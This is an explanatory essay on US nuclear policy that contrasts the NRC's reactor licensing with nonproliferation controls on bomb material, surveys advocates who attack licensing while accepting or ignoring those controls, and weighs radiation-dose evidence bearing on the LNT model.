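# Supporting nuclear nonproliferation while opposing the licensing of civilian nuclear power

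## What are the two kinds of nuclear rules?

Governments regulate nuclear technology because of two dangers. A reactor accident can spread radioactive material over the surrounding land, and the uranium or plutonium that runs a reactor can, in the right form, fuel a bomb. In the United States, one set of rules deals with accidents. Its core is reactor licensing, the requirement to get federal approval before building or running a reactor. The other set, called nonproliferation, consists of treaties, inspections, export rules and material controls meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that has licensed civilian reactors and nuclear materials since 1975, is involved in both.

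Many American writers who favor growth and lighter regulation want to reduce or end reactor licensing while keeping strict controls on bomb material. Whether these views are consistent depends partly on how much a reactor and a bomb have in common.

### Fission, enrichment and plutonium

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, and the process repeats, the result is a chain reaction. Uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium can sustain a chain reaction, which makes them fissile materials. In a power reactor, operators hold the reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to exactly one more. In a bomb, the fissions have to multiply enormously within about a millionth of a second,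 before the energy blows the material apart.

Uranium from a mine contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and seldom splits. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, so the uranium must first be enriched, usually in centrifuges that spin it as a gas and separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. By international practice, uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and anything from 20% up is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Inspectors treat HEU as directly usable in weapons, although weapon states have generally preferred about 90%. Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%.

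Ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb. At 5% enrichment, the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons. A water-cooled reactor can still sustain a chain reaction because the water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. But a reaction that depends on slowed neutrons is too slow for a nuclear explosion, and the fuel would overheat and melt or burst long before one could occur. Without the water, no quantity of this fuel can sustain a chain reaction.

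Turning fresh fuel into bomb material would therefore take further enrichment, though less than one might expect from the percentages. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235, and suppose for simplicity that the plant removes only uranium-238. It must remove 860 atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, another 105 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Arms controllers therefore worry about an enrichment plant whatever its owner intends to sell, and worry less about a power reactor that runs on purchased fuel.

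Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. It hardly exists in nature, but in a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and then decays over several days into plutonium-239. Ordinary fuel is about 1% plutonium when it leaves the reactor after several years, so a large reactor that discharges 20 tonnes of fuel a year produces about 200 kilograms of plutonium in that time. Nobody can use this plutonium until it is extracted from the fuel rods by reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel. Workers must do this by remote control behind thick shielding because the fragments left over from fission are intensely radioactive.

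Those same fragments make a reactor dangerous to people nearby. They keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first several percent of the reactor's full power. If cooling fails, that heat can melt the fuel and drive radioactive material out of the building, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Such an accident contaminates land and harms people, but it doesn't produce a weapon or require weapon-usable material.

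### Licensing a reactor

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States applies to the NRC for a license. Former NRC commissioner Hanson (2025) writes in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* that reactor safety consists of controlling the reaction, removing heat and containing leaks. For every design, the agency has traditionally asked what could go wrong, what equipment or procedures would prevent it or limit the damage, and what data and models support those answers. Before granting a license, the staff must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety.

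The applicant submits thousands of pages, including a safety analysis, an environmental report, and plans for emergencies and site security. NRC engineers review them, send back questions and write their own evaluation. Critics object most to two of the radiation standards the engineers apply: the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe level (the linear no-threshold model, or LNT) and the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives a separate opinion. People with a stake in the outcome can contest the application before a board of administrative judges, and the commissioners make the final decision.

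This arrangement is older than the NRC. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, by the agency's historian (Walker 2000), describes much the same sequence of staff, advisory committee and commissioners in the 1950s. Officials then had too little operating experience to write general standards, so they had to judge each plant individually. The committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that "the determination that the hazard is acceptably low is a matter of competent judgment." Engineers know far more now, but a licensing decision is still a judgment about a particular reactor at a particular site, and much of the dispute over the NRC is about how cautious that judgment should be.

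The NRC's regulations fill Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and applicants can choose among several of its numbered parts:

- Part 50 is the original two-step route. The company gets a construction permit, builds, and then applies for an operating license. Walker notes that officials chose this sequence so that building could start while some safety questions were still open, and that they knew the wisdom of this was disputable.
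- Part 52 allows a combined license, which settles most questions before construction begins. A vendor can also get a standard design certified once for use at many sites. The two newest large US reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took this route.
- Part 53 dates from 2026. Parts 50 and 52 grew up around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and the new part sets goals for safety performance that any technology can try to meet. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* gives April 29, 2026 as its effective date and warns that the extra freedom comes with more analytical work, since applicants have to build robust risk models. The NRC expects it to let developers complete licensing in stages and to cut time and cost.

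Some reactors need no NRC license. The Atomic Energy Act, the basic US nuclear statute, lets the Department of Energy run reactors for its own programs and lets the military run them for national security. The Navy has done so since the submarine *Nautilus* in 1954. Hanson points out that neither exception covers a plant whose purpose is to sell power.

The licensing system is changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale in Executive Order 14300, and the revisions came out through 2026. A rule from October sets timetables for contested hearings, which used to take years. Hearings will now start while the staff is still reviewing the application, and the agency aims to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months, according to its release *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*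 (Newsroom America, 2026). The rule does not change the standards for a license. In November the NRC announced that the advisory committee would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, Newsroom America, 2026).

Another rule from October gives a company seeking a commercial license an explicit way to rely on an earlier authorization of the same design by the Energy Department or the military. The NRC describes this as an additional means of demonstrating a design's safety functions. The rule is relevant to Hanson's worry that approvals by the Energy Department, which works less publicly than the NRC, could become a way around the commission. Its effective date is November 25, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

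In July, Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* on a 553-page proposal that may be the largest change to reactor licensing in a generation. A separate proposal would create another licensing route, Part 57, for very small reactors and others of comparable risk. HPS (2026), the professional society of radiation-protection specialists, listed it for release in March.

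### Treaties, inspections and guards

The rules on bomb material begin with an international agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to work toward disarmament. The treaty also affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so its drafters plainly thought a country could have reactors without bombs if someone monitored the material.

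The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system, does the monitoring through safeguards, which are a form of auditing. Countries declare what nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring samples, counting fuel assemblies, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared work. The IAEA has no guards and cannot stop anyone from taking material. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react.

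The scope of IAEA inspections varies by country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and items there, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors to selected facilities under voluntary offers, which let them withdraw material from safeguards. The United States is one of the five, so it tracks bomb material mostly under domestic law.

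American export rules extend the system to other countries. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement with a foreign government before any significant export of reactors or nuclear fuel. The partner in a "123 agreement" typically accepts safeguards, renounces any explosive use and agrees to get US consent before it enriches or reprocesses American-supplied material. Congress can block the agreement. Even after an agreement takes effect, a company needs an NRC export license under Part 110 to ship a reactor, its major components or its fuel.

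The Department of Energy controls exports of nuclear know-how under Part 810. A company may share ordinary reactor technology with countries on a list of "generally authorized destinations" without asking first. Sharing it with other countries requires case-by-case approval from the Secretary of Energy, as does helping any country with enrichment or reprocessing. The list is also a tool of foreign policy, and the department added Thailand to it on June 16, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand*.

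The main domestic rules are Part 73, on physical protection, and Part 74, on accounting. They apply to special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Part 74 requires licensees to keep records and file reports once they hold a gram of it, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. Larger holdings require stricter accounting, including regular tests designed to detect an "abrupt loss," which the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, defines as a loss between one test and the next.

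Part 73 is only partly about weapons. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) explains that it covers two threats: theft or diversion of nuclear material, and radiological sabotage. Sabotage means a deliberate attack that releases radiation, so the harm is the kind a reactor accident causes. Section 73.55, which requires armed guards at power reactors, exists to prevent such attacks. A person could consistently want heavy guard on separated plutonium and less at a power plant, or fear saboteurs more than thieves, so the word "security" is too loose to separate the two bodies of rules.

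### How the material is counted

Unlike reactor licensing, which depends on judgment, much of material control is based on weight. The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity," roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the values in the agency's 2022 glossary: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 kilograms of uranium-233, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in LEU. These values allow for processing losses and, according to the glossary, should not be confused with critical masses, the minimum amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors use the values as goals, but smaller amounts are not necessarily harmless.

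The glossary classes plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU as "direct-use" material and LEU as "indirect-use," since LEU would need more enrichment first. A kilogram of uranium-235 therefore counts for a third as much in reactor fuel as in HEU. At 4.5% enrichment, one significant quantity, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, is contained in about 1.7 tonnes of uranium. A large reactor that loads 20 tonnes of this fuel a year receives about 12 significant quantities of indirect-use material and discharges about 25 significant quantities of plutonium in its used fuel.

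The United States sorts material by a different scale, which decides how heavily a site must guard it. The strictest class, Category I, begins at a "formula quantity." eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions* gives the formula:

$$\text{grams} = \text{grams of U-235} + 2.5 \times (\text{grams of U-233} + \text{grams of plutonium})$$

Uranium-235 counts toward the sum only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more (HEU), and the threshold is 5,000. Two kilograms of plutonium reaches it, because 2,000 × 2.5 = 5,000. So does 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, or 3 kilograms of that uranium-235 plus 800 grams of plutonium (3,000 + 2,000). Part 74 uses the same formula for accounting, as its definitions in the eCFR show. These figures were in force on July 8, 2026. The NRC did not propose to change the formula's definition in its security overhaul that June.

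The full scale, for one material at a time, looks like this:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10% but under 20% | none | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
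| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but under 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Ordinary power-reactor fuel stays in Category III no matter how much of it a company owns. HALEU enriched to 10% or more can fall into Category II. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* describes this fuel as potentially useful to terrorists seeking a weapon. Category I is rare in the civilian economy. The plants in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, that make fuel for Navy reactors are Category I sites, which must maintain armed response teams and drill them against mock attackers.

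The American thresholds for Category I are a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and a fifth for HEU. The IAEA uses its quantities to look for diversion by a government across everything a country has declared. The NRC uses its thresholds to set when an individual site must post its strongest guard, and the lower thresholds make sense if thieves might strike more than once.

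A single used fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor contains four or five kilograms of plutonium, more than twice the Category I threshold. NRC rules nonetheless relax the theft requirements for material that gives off more than 100 rem of radiation an hour at three feet, a dose rate that would make a thief gravely ill within hours. Reprocessing removes the radioactive waste that provides this protection, so the separated plutonium must be guarded as Category I material.

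### One agency for both

American law controlled bomb material before it licensed any reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created what Walker calls a virtual government monopoly under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's priorities were secrecy, raw materials and new weapons, and private companies were excluded. Licensing began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private reactors and made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Even then, the government kept ownership of the fissile material and lent it to the utilities.

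Walker judges those jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible," and the conflict between them appeared early. In 1955 one AEC commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that "unnecessary regulation" would end the new technology before it got started, a concern that today's critics of the NRC might share. The next year a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that it didn't have enough information to say the plant could run there without endangering the public, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway. The reactor, Fermi 1, opened in the 1960s and had a partial fuel meltdown in 1966.

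Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Weapons work and the promotion of nuclear energy went to another new agency, which Congress folded into the Department of Energy in 1977. In remarks that Hanson quotes, President Ford said the split should end the concern about one agency both developing and regulating nuclear technology.

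So the split of the 1970s separated promoters from regulators but kept reactor safety and the control of bomb material together, with much of both going to the NRC. The agency licenses reactors under Parts 50, 52 and 53, writes and enforces the guarding and accounting rules in Parts 73 and 74, and licenses exports under Part 110. The NRC (2026) describes its mission as protecting public health, safety and security and regulating the civilian use of nuclear materials. Its schedule of pending rules, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), lists reactor licensing, physical security, materials licensing and export requirements together, all under the same executive order.

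A single application can raise both kinds of question. In 2009 the reactor company GE Hitachi asked the NRC to license a commercial plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. This was an application for an industrial license, but it also raised questions about proliferation. Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, lists several: whether success would inspire other countries to develop the method, whether the company could keep the classified details secret for decades, and whether a laser plant would be harder for inspectors to find because it would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less power. Refusing the license was also risky, because the Australian firm that invented the process might have taken it to another country. The NRC granted the license in 2012, but GE Hitachi never built the plant.

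Being "against the NRC" can therefore mean several things. A critic may want faster reactor reviews, looser radiation standards, or no federal licensing of reactors at all, and none of these need change the controls on plutonium. Closing the agency would change them, and someone else would have to license reactor exports, set the guard force at Erwin, and check the plutonium accounts.

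## Who attacks reactor licensing but accepts controls on bomb material?

Many people attack the NRC's reactor licensing, but few of them have written that they accept the controls on bomb material. Jack Devanney, one of the best-known critics, has written at length about both subjects, and he accepts some of the controls and rejects others. Most of the others write about reactors and not bombs. They may take the controls for granted, since almost nobody wants plutonium on open sale, or they may never have asked which parts of the NRC do what.

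### Jack Devanney

Devanney spent four years building tankers in Korea. His company, ThorCon, wants to build molten-salt reactors in Indonesia, so he has a commercial stake in the subject. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), he argued that nuclear power is cheaper and safer than every alternative, or would be if regulators and a complacent industry allowed it. According to Crawford's (2021) review, the book proposed keeping the NRC but having it replace LNT and ALARA with fixed dose limits and let developers test prototypes before licensing. A tax on nuclear electricity would fund the agency, so that it would benefit when the industry grew.

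Devanney has since given up on the NRC. In *Can the NRC be Reborn?*, he lists what a reformed agency would have to do, decides it never will, and concludes that "the only way out is to abolish the NRC" and set up a much smaller body. That body would enforce radiation limits and compensation payments and provide sites for testing.

In *Can Congress Regulate Nuclear Directly?*, Devanney explains the two stages of his draft law, the Nuclear Reorganization Act. A developer first tests a prototype at a federal site. Before the test, an insurer must agree to cover it, and a federal authority and a private "certification society," like the companies that inspect ships, must approve the plan. If the prototype performs well, they certify the design. The certification society can appeal a refusal to a seven-member board. The Council of Lloyd's, which governs the London insurance market, would appoint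 one of the members. After certification, the federal government has almost no say in whether or where anyone builds the plant, and it issues no license for it. It checks the site against the certificate, calculates how much insurance the plant must carry, enforces the radiation limits, and closes the plant "if and only if it loses its insurance." States and towns run their own permitting however they like.

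An insurer can price a radiation release because it will have to pay the people exposed. Plutonium theft doesn't fit that scheme, and Devanney's outline doesn't assign anyone to count the plutonium. Taken literally, the shutdown rule would keep the government from closing a plant that had lost track of its fuel. He was presumably thinking only of safety, and other laws could still cover the material. One commenter on *Can the NRC be Reborn?* noticed the gap and proposed putting the military in charge of material and security.

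Under the preamble to Devanney's draft law, which he published in *The Nuclear Reorganization Act*, the federal government would be responsible for defense against terrorists, and nuclear plants would need "only normal industrial security," about what a large chemical works has. If an attack released radiation, the federal treasury would compensate the victims. For a plant that runs on ordinary fuel, this proposal mainly concerns sabotage. But the preamble makes no exception for a plant whose HALEU puts it in Category II.

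He took up proliferation in March 2024, in *A Desecrated Pledge*. He concedes that a civilian program can shorten the time between a country's decision to get a bomb and its having one, that it can conceal weapons work or provide a cover story for it, and that enrichment is "obviously dual-use." He considers power reactors a poor source of plutonium for weapons, since nearly all the countries with weapons used special-purpose reactors instead. He also doubts that anything short of force will stop a determined government, writing that "any country that wants a bomb can have it."

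Devanney accepts the controls of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as he reads it. A country should give up any weapons program and "let the IAEA inspect whatever they want." In return it may enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel as it pleases. He cites William Foster, who led the US delegation and told the Senate in 1968 that the treaty would permit enrichment, and even stockpiles of fissile material, under safeguards. By this standard Iran was entitled to any enrichment plant it wanted, but Devanney thinks it broke the treaty by refusing full inspection and combining enrichment with a weapons program.

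Devanney rejects most of what supplier countries have added to the treaty, including the 123 agreements and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that coordinates rules on nuclear sales. He overstates what the agreements demand, since the typical one requires US consent for enrichment and reprocessing but doesn't ban either outright. His practical objection is harder to dismiss. In 1977 the Carter administration threatened to stop fuel shipments to countries that took up reprocessing. Devanney says this taught them not to rely on American fuel and gave them a strong reason to become self-sufficient. If he is right, pressuring countries to avoid sensitive technology can lead them to develop it themselves.

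Devanney would therefore abolish the NRC and keep international inspection. Many arms controllers would call this version of the combined position lax, because the enrichment plants he would allow most freely are what they fear most. Few other reformers share his view of the NRC. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) hopes for a surge of new licenses and wants "narrowly targeted adjustments," such as lower application fees and an end to mandatory hearings.

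### Critics who leave weapons out

Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress, an organization that promotes the study of technological progress. In his review, he called Devanney's arguments "compelling" but said he did not yet know enough to evaluate them fully. He also listed important topics the book had failed to address, starting with weapons proliferation, but did not discuss proliferation himself. His review therefore gives qualified support to the attack on licensing and takes no position on controlling bomb material.

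Josh Smith, energy policy lead at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, has fewer doubts. His *Streamline US Nuclear Regulation for Energy Abundance* (2025) asks Congress to replace ALARA and LNT, let companies propose their own safety measures, open federal land to reactors, and withhold federal energy money from states that ban nuclear power. It does not mention bombs, enrichment or safeguards. It quotes "one engineer at a nuclear company," who complains that the only test under ALARA is whether the company can afford to reduce the dose further. The engineer is Devanney, and the words come from his newsletter essay *ALARA*. Crawford and Smith both drew on Devanney, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

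The institute has also served as a "thought partner" in a lawsuit against the NRC over small reactors, according to Wired's *States and Startups Are Suing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The plaintiffs argue in part that such reactors use insignificant amounts of nuclear material, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Texas, Utah and Small Modular Reactor (SMR) Developer Launch Lawsuit*. They presumably think that larger amounts deserve control, but the argument is theirs, and calling it the institute's policy on bomb material would go too far.

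In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, criticized the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until someone shows it to be safe. He blamed it for preventing the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power and called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime." The word "civilian" suggests that he distinguishes power from weapons, but he doesn't say in that passage where he draws the line or who should enforce it. He had already called for "1,000 new state-of-the-art nuclear power plants" in America and Europe, according to the nuclear investment fund Nucleation Capital (2023). In a conversation that his firm published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he said the creation of the NRC "guarantees that won't happen." He was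 answering a question about energy for AI and didn't mention bombs.

The other essay, *How to Scale Nuclear Power*, by Ryan McEntush, came out two days after the manifesto. McEntush wants the NRC to approve designs faster and points startups to national laboratories and the military, where they can build a first reactor without waiting for the NRC. He also wants easier access to "highly-enriched uranium fuel." Read literally, this means commercial trade in weapon-usable material, but he probably meant HALEU. He describes French reprocessing, fuel made with recovered plutonium, and reactors that breed uranium-233 from thorium, and he expects these methods to become "increasingly compelling." He never mentions proliferation, although plutonium and uranium-233 can both be used in bombs.

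Ted Nordhaus's op-ed *Time to stop confusing nuclear weapons with nuclear power* seems at first to address the subject directly. Nordhaus cofounded the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear environmental think tank. The op-ed appeared in The Hill in May 2017, after a storage tunnel partly collapsed at Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium for weapons. Anti-nuclear groups had treated the accident as a failure of nuclear energy. Nordhaus replied that "neither the physics nor the technologies are the same," and that different institutions manage weapons and power.

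Nordhaus was right that the collapse of a tunnel at a weapons site is little evidence about the safety of a power plant, but he needed better reasons. He gets the physics wrong when he writes that weapons today fuse atoms while reactors harness the decay of radioactive elements. A modern thermonuclear weapon needs a fission bomb to set off the fusion, and reactors run on fission too. His point about institutions is also shaky, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which he credits with regulating nuclear power from the beginning, was also making the bombs.

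In the op-ed, Nordhaus cites tight regulation by the NRC as a point in nuclear power's favor and asks for "proper public support and oversight." He does not attack licensing there, though his institute has criticized the agency elsewhere, including in its magazine, the Breakthrough Journal. He says nothing about controls on fissile material. But he supplies a premise that others can use: if power and weapons are separate technologies, a government can relax its controls on one without changing its controls on the other.

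| Advocate | Proposal for the NRC | Acceptance of controls on bomb material | Enrichment and reprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanney | Abolish it | Stated for IAEA inspection, refused for most supplier rules | Any treaty member may do both |
| Crawford, 2021 | Sympathetic to Devanney's reforms | Absent | No position |
| Nordhaus, 2017 | Keep proper oversight | Absent | No position |
| Abundance Institute | Replace ALARA and LNT, exempt small reactors | Absent | No position |
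| Andreessen | Blames it for blocking new plants | Implied at most | No position |
| McEntush | Speed up approvals | Absent | Favors easier fuel supply and recycling |

### Three ways to separate power from bombs

The claim that nuclear power and weapons are separate technologies also has supporters outside the deregulation camp. Bhaskar Sunkara, founding editor of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, wrote in 2021 that "we can and should separate these two," just as we separate bombs from nuclear medicine. CounterPunch's *The Problems with the Pro-Nuclear Left* (2021) quotes him to disagree with him. A post on a pro-nuclear blog, Atomic Insights' *U. S. should strengthen and export its atomic energy capabilities*, attributes the association between power and weapons to the discovery of fission on the eve of a world war. Otherwise, it argues, the word "nuclear" would probably have meant electricity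 first and explosives second.

That may explain why the public connects the two, but arms controllers are thinking of enrichment. Even The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Is Not the Way*, an essay against nuclear expansion, concedes that commercial reactor fuel is useless in a bomb and objects instead to the plants that enrich it. The two sides can therefore agree about the reactor itself, but they disagree about the rest of the fuel cycle. A writer who mentions only "nuclear power" leaves it unclear whether that includes enrichment.

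Critics have a better argument if they admit the overlap and rely on controls. If inspectors track the material, exporters screen their customers and guards protect the stocks, then licensing the reactor adds little protection against bombs, and a critic can attack it on grounds of safety and cost. None of the critics above spells this out, though Devanney's views come close. The fullest defense of the controls comes from Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that favors more American nuclear exports. Its *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) maintains that safeguards make secret diversion "extremely difficult" and that an American exporter needs approval from several levels of government. The NRC gives some of those approvals, so this argument gives little support for abolishing it. Devanney would scrap much of the same export system, so people who rely on controls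 may be relying on different ones.

Iran had hidden enrichment work for well over a decade when an opposition group exposed its plant at Natanz in 2002, so Energy for Growth Hub is too generous when it calls the IAEA "a capable watchdog" and claims that the world caught the violations by Iran and North Korea immediately. Henry Sokolski, a longtime critic of nuclear exports, complains in *Moving Beyond Pretense* that governments promise stronger safeguards and "proliferation-resistant" plants while they promote nuclear power and play down its dangers. *Pro-nuclear environmentalists in denial about power/weapons connections*, an article in WISE International's anti-nuclear newsletter, cites Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, who described a "shoestring budget" comparable to a local police department's. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on inspectors abroad, but they don't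 show that an NRC safety review of a reactor in Texas would make up for the inspectors' weaknesses.

Devanney and McEntush would also loosen controls on enrichment or reprocessing. Devanney defends governments' right to do both under inspection, where the danger is that a government may later decide to build weapons. McEntush wants fuel for American startups, where the main danger is theft. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, took a stricter position in Scientific American in 2025. He wants the United States to support only "bomb-resistant reactors and nuclear fuel," and he objected to executive orders that May because they directed officials to facilitate the bomb-prone kind. His position concerns the fuel cycle and has little to do with accident risk, so someone could adopt it and still want much lighter licensing for ordinary reactors.

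### People who treat reactors and bombs alike

Other writers avoid any tension by favoring restrictions on both nuclear power and bomb material. In *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs*, Lovins, Lovins and Ross (1980) called the proliferation problem, as governments posed it, "insoluble." Governments had assumed that nuclear power must spread and that efforts against the bomb must not get in its way. Lovins and colleagues rejected this assumption and argued that without commercial nuclear power, the ingredients of a bomb would no longer be ordinary goods, so anyone trying to get them would be conspicuous.

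Later opponents have extended the argument. The advocacy group Public Citizen finds a "fatal flaw" in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise of peaceful nuclear energy on which Devanney rests his whole case. The physicist M. V. Ramana, who wrote *Nuclear Is Not the Solution* (2024), argues that nuclear power makes nuclear war more likely, as extracts in Friedemann's *Nuclear power is not the solution* show. A report from George Washington University (2024) warns that small reactors "distributed everywhere" would add to the risks of proliferation and terrorism. Devanney's history of the treaty reveals a problem for all of these opponents. Countries without weapons insisted on Article IV when they agreed to give up the bomb, so trying to withdraw it could also end inspections of those countries.

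Some people see a close link between reactors and bombs and still want more reactors. According to a hostile account by Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018), Michael Shellenberger, a prominent campaigner for nuclear power, argues that a power program deters a country's enemies even if the country never builds a weapon ("a bomb isn't even required"), and that American exporters should advertise this. Gilinsky and Sokolski agree with him about the link but want fewer exports, and they wanted any agreement with Saudi Arabia to deny it the capacity to make nuclear explosives.

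The investor Peter Thiel is harder to classify. He has said that building nuclear power plants is "only one step away from building nuclear weapons," and he suspects that this link, more than regulation, is why nuclear energy stalled. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, which quotes him, includes a reply blaming the NRC instead. Yet Sourcery's *Made in America* reports that Thiel has joined the board of General Matter, a company that plans to produce enriched uranium for reactors, including HALEU.

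No prominent figure in this debate seems to distrust the state enough to want it out of both reactor safety and the control of bomb material. Shellenberger would let more governments acquire the potential to make bombs, but governments would still control it. Even Devanney, who wants almost no federal say over where a reactor goes, would let international inspectors into every nuclear plant in the country.

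## How strong is the case against reactor licensing?

Critics argue that licensing makes reactors too expensive, so utilities burn coal and gas instead, which kill far more people. Under the theory that every dose of radiation can kill someone, they say, no exposure is ever low enough, and the NRC can always ask for another reduction. They add that the agency has little reason to hurry, because it charges applicants by the hour and the public blames it for accidents but not for plants that nobody builds.

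The critics are right about coal and gas. They are also right that changing requirements in the 1970s made American reactors more expensive. They have much less evidence that LNT and ALARA caused the increase.

### Does every dose kill someone?

Scientists measure radiation doses in sieverts, a unit weighted for biological harm. An average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural and artificial sources, and a flight across the country adds about 0.035, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

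Suppose 100,000 people each receive one extra millisievert. Radiation-protection bodies commonly assume a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, so LNT gives:

$$100{,}000 \times 0.001\ \text{Sv} \times 0.05\ \text{per Sv} = 5\ \text{deaths}$$

A model with a threshold at 100 millisieverts predicts no deaths, because nobody's dose came near it. No study of these people could distinguish between the two models, because about 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by a hundred.

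Critics think LNT overstates the danger because cells repair damaged DNA. In Crawford's summary of Devanney's case, cells can repair breaks that occur slowly but make far more mistakes when many occur at once. A dose spread over years should then do less harm than the same dose received in an afternoon, whereas LNT predicts equal harm. One of Devanney's examples is Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium after misdiagnosing him with terminal cancer. Stevens received 64 sieverts over more than twenty years, at least ten times the dose that would have killed him if received all at once, and died of heart failure at 79. His survival shows that timing matters at enormous doses, but not whether a small dose raises the risk of cancer by a fraction of a percent.

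Devanney would replace LNT with an S-shaped curve. Under his curve, every dose carries some risk, but the risk from a small dose is orders of magnitude lower than LNT predicts. In the example above, it would predict well under one death.

The most useful evidence comes from nuclear workers, who wore dosimeters and received their doses slowly. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson et al., 2023) followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom about 28,000 died of solid cancers, a group that excludes leukemia. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose (for the radiation most of these workers received, a gray is about the same as a sievert). For doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain. Below 20 milligrays, the estimate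 was still positive but compatible with no effect. Pappas says worker studies found harm below 100 millirem, which is probably a slip, since 100 milligrays is a hundred times as much.

These results count heavily against a threshold at 100 millisieverts and the idea that slow exposure is nearly harmless, but they aren't conclusive. The team had no records of who smoked, although leaving out lung cancer hardly changed the result. Evidence from other populations is more reassuring. Nair and colleagues (2009), in *Background radiation and cancer incidence in Kerala, India*, followed about 70,000 people on a coast with naturally radioactive sand and found no rise in cancer with dose, but their margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest effect. Nobody has direct evidence either way at one millisievert, where LNT is an extrapolation from higher doses.

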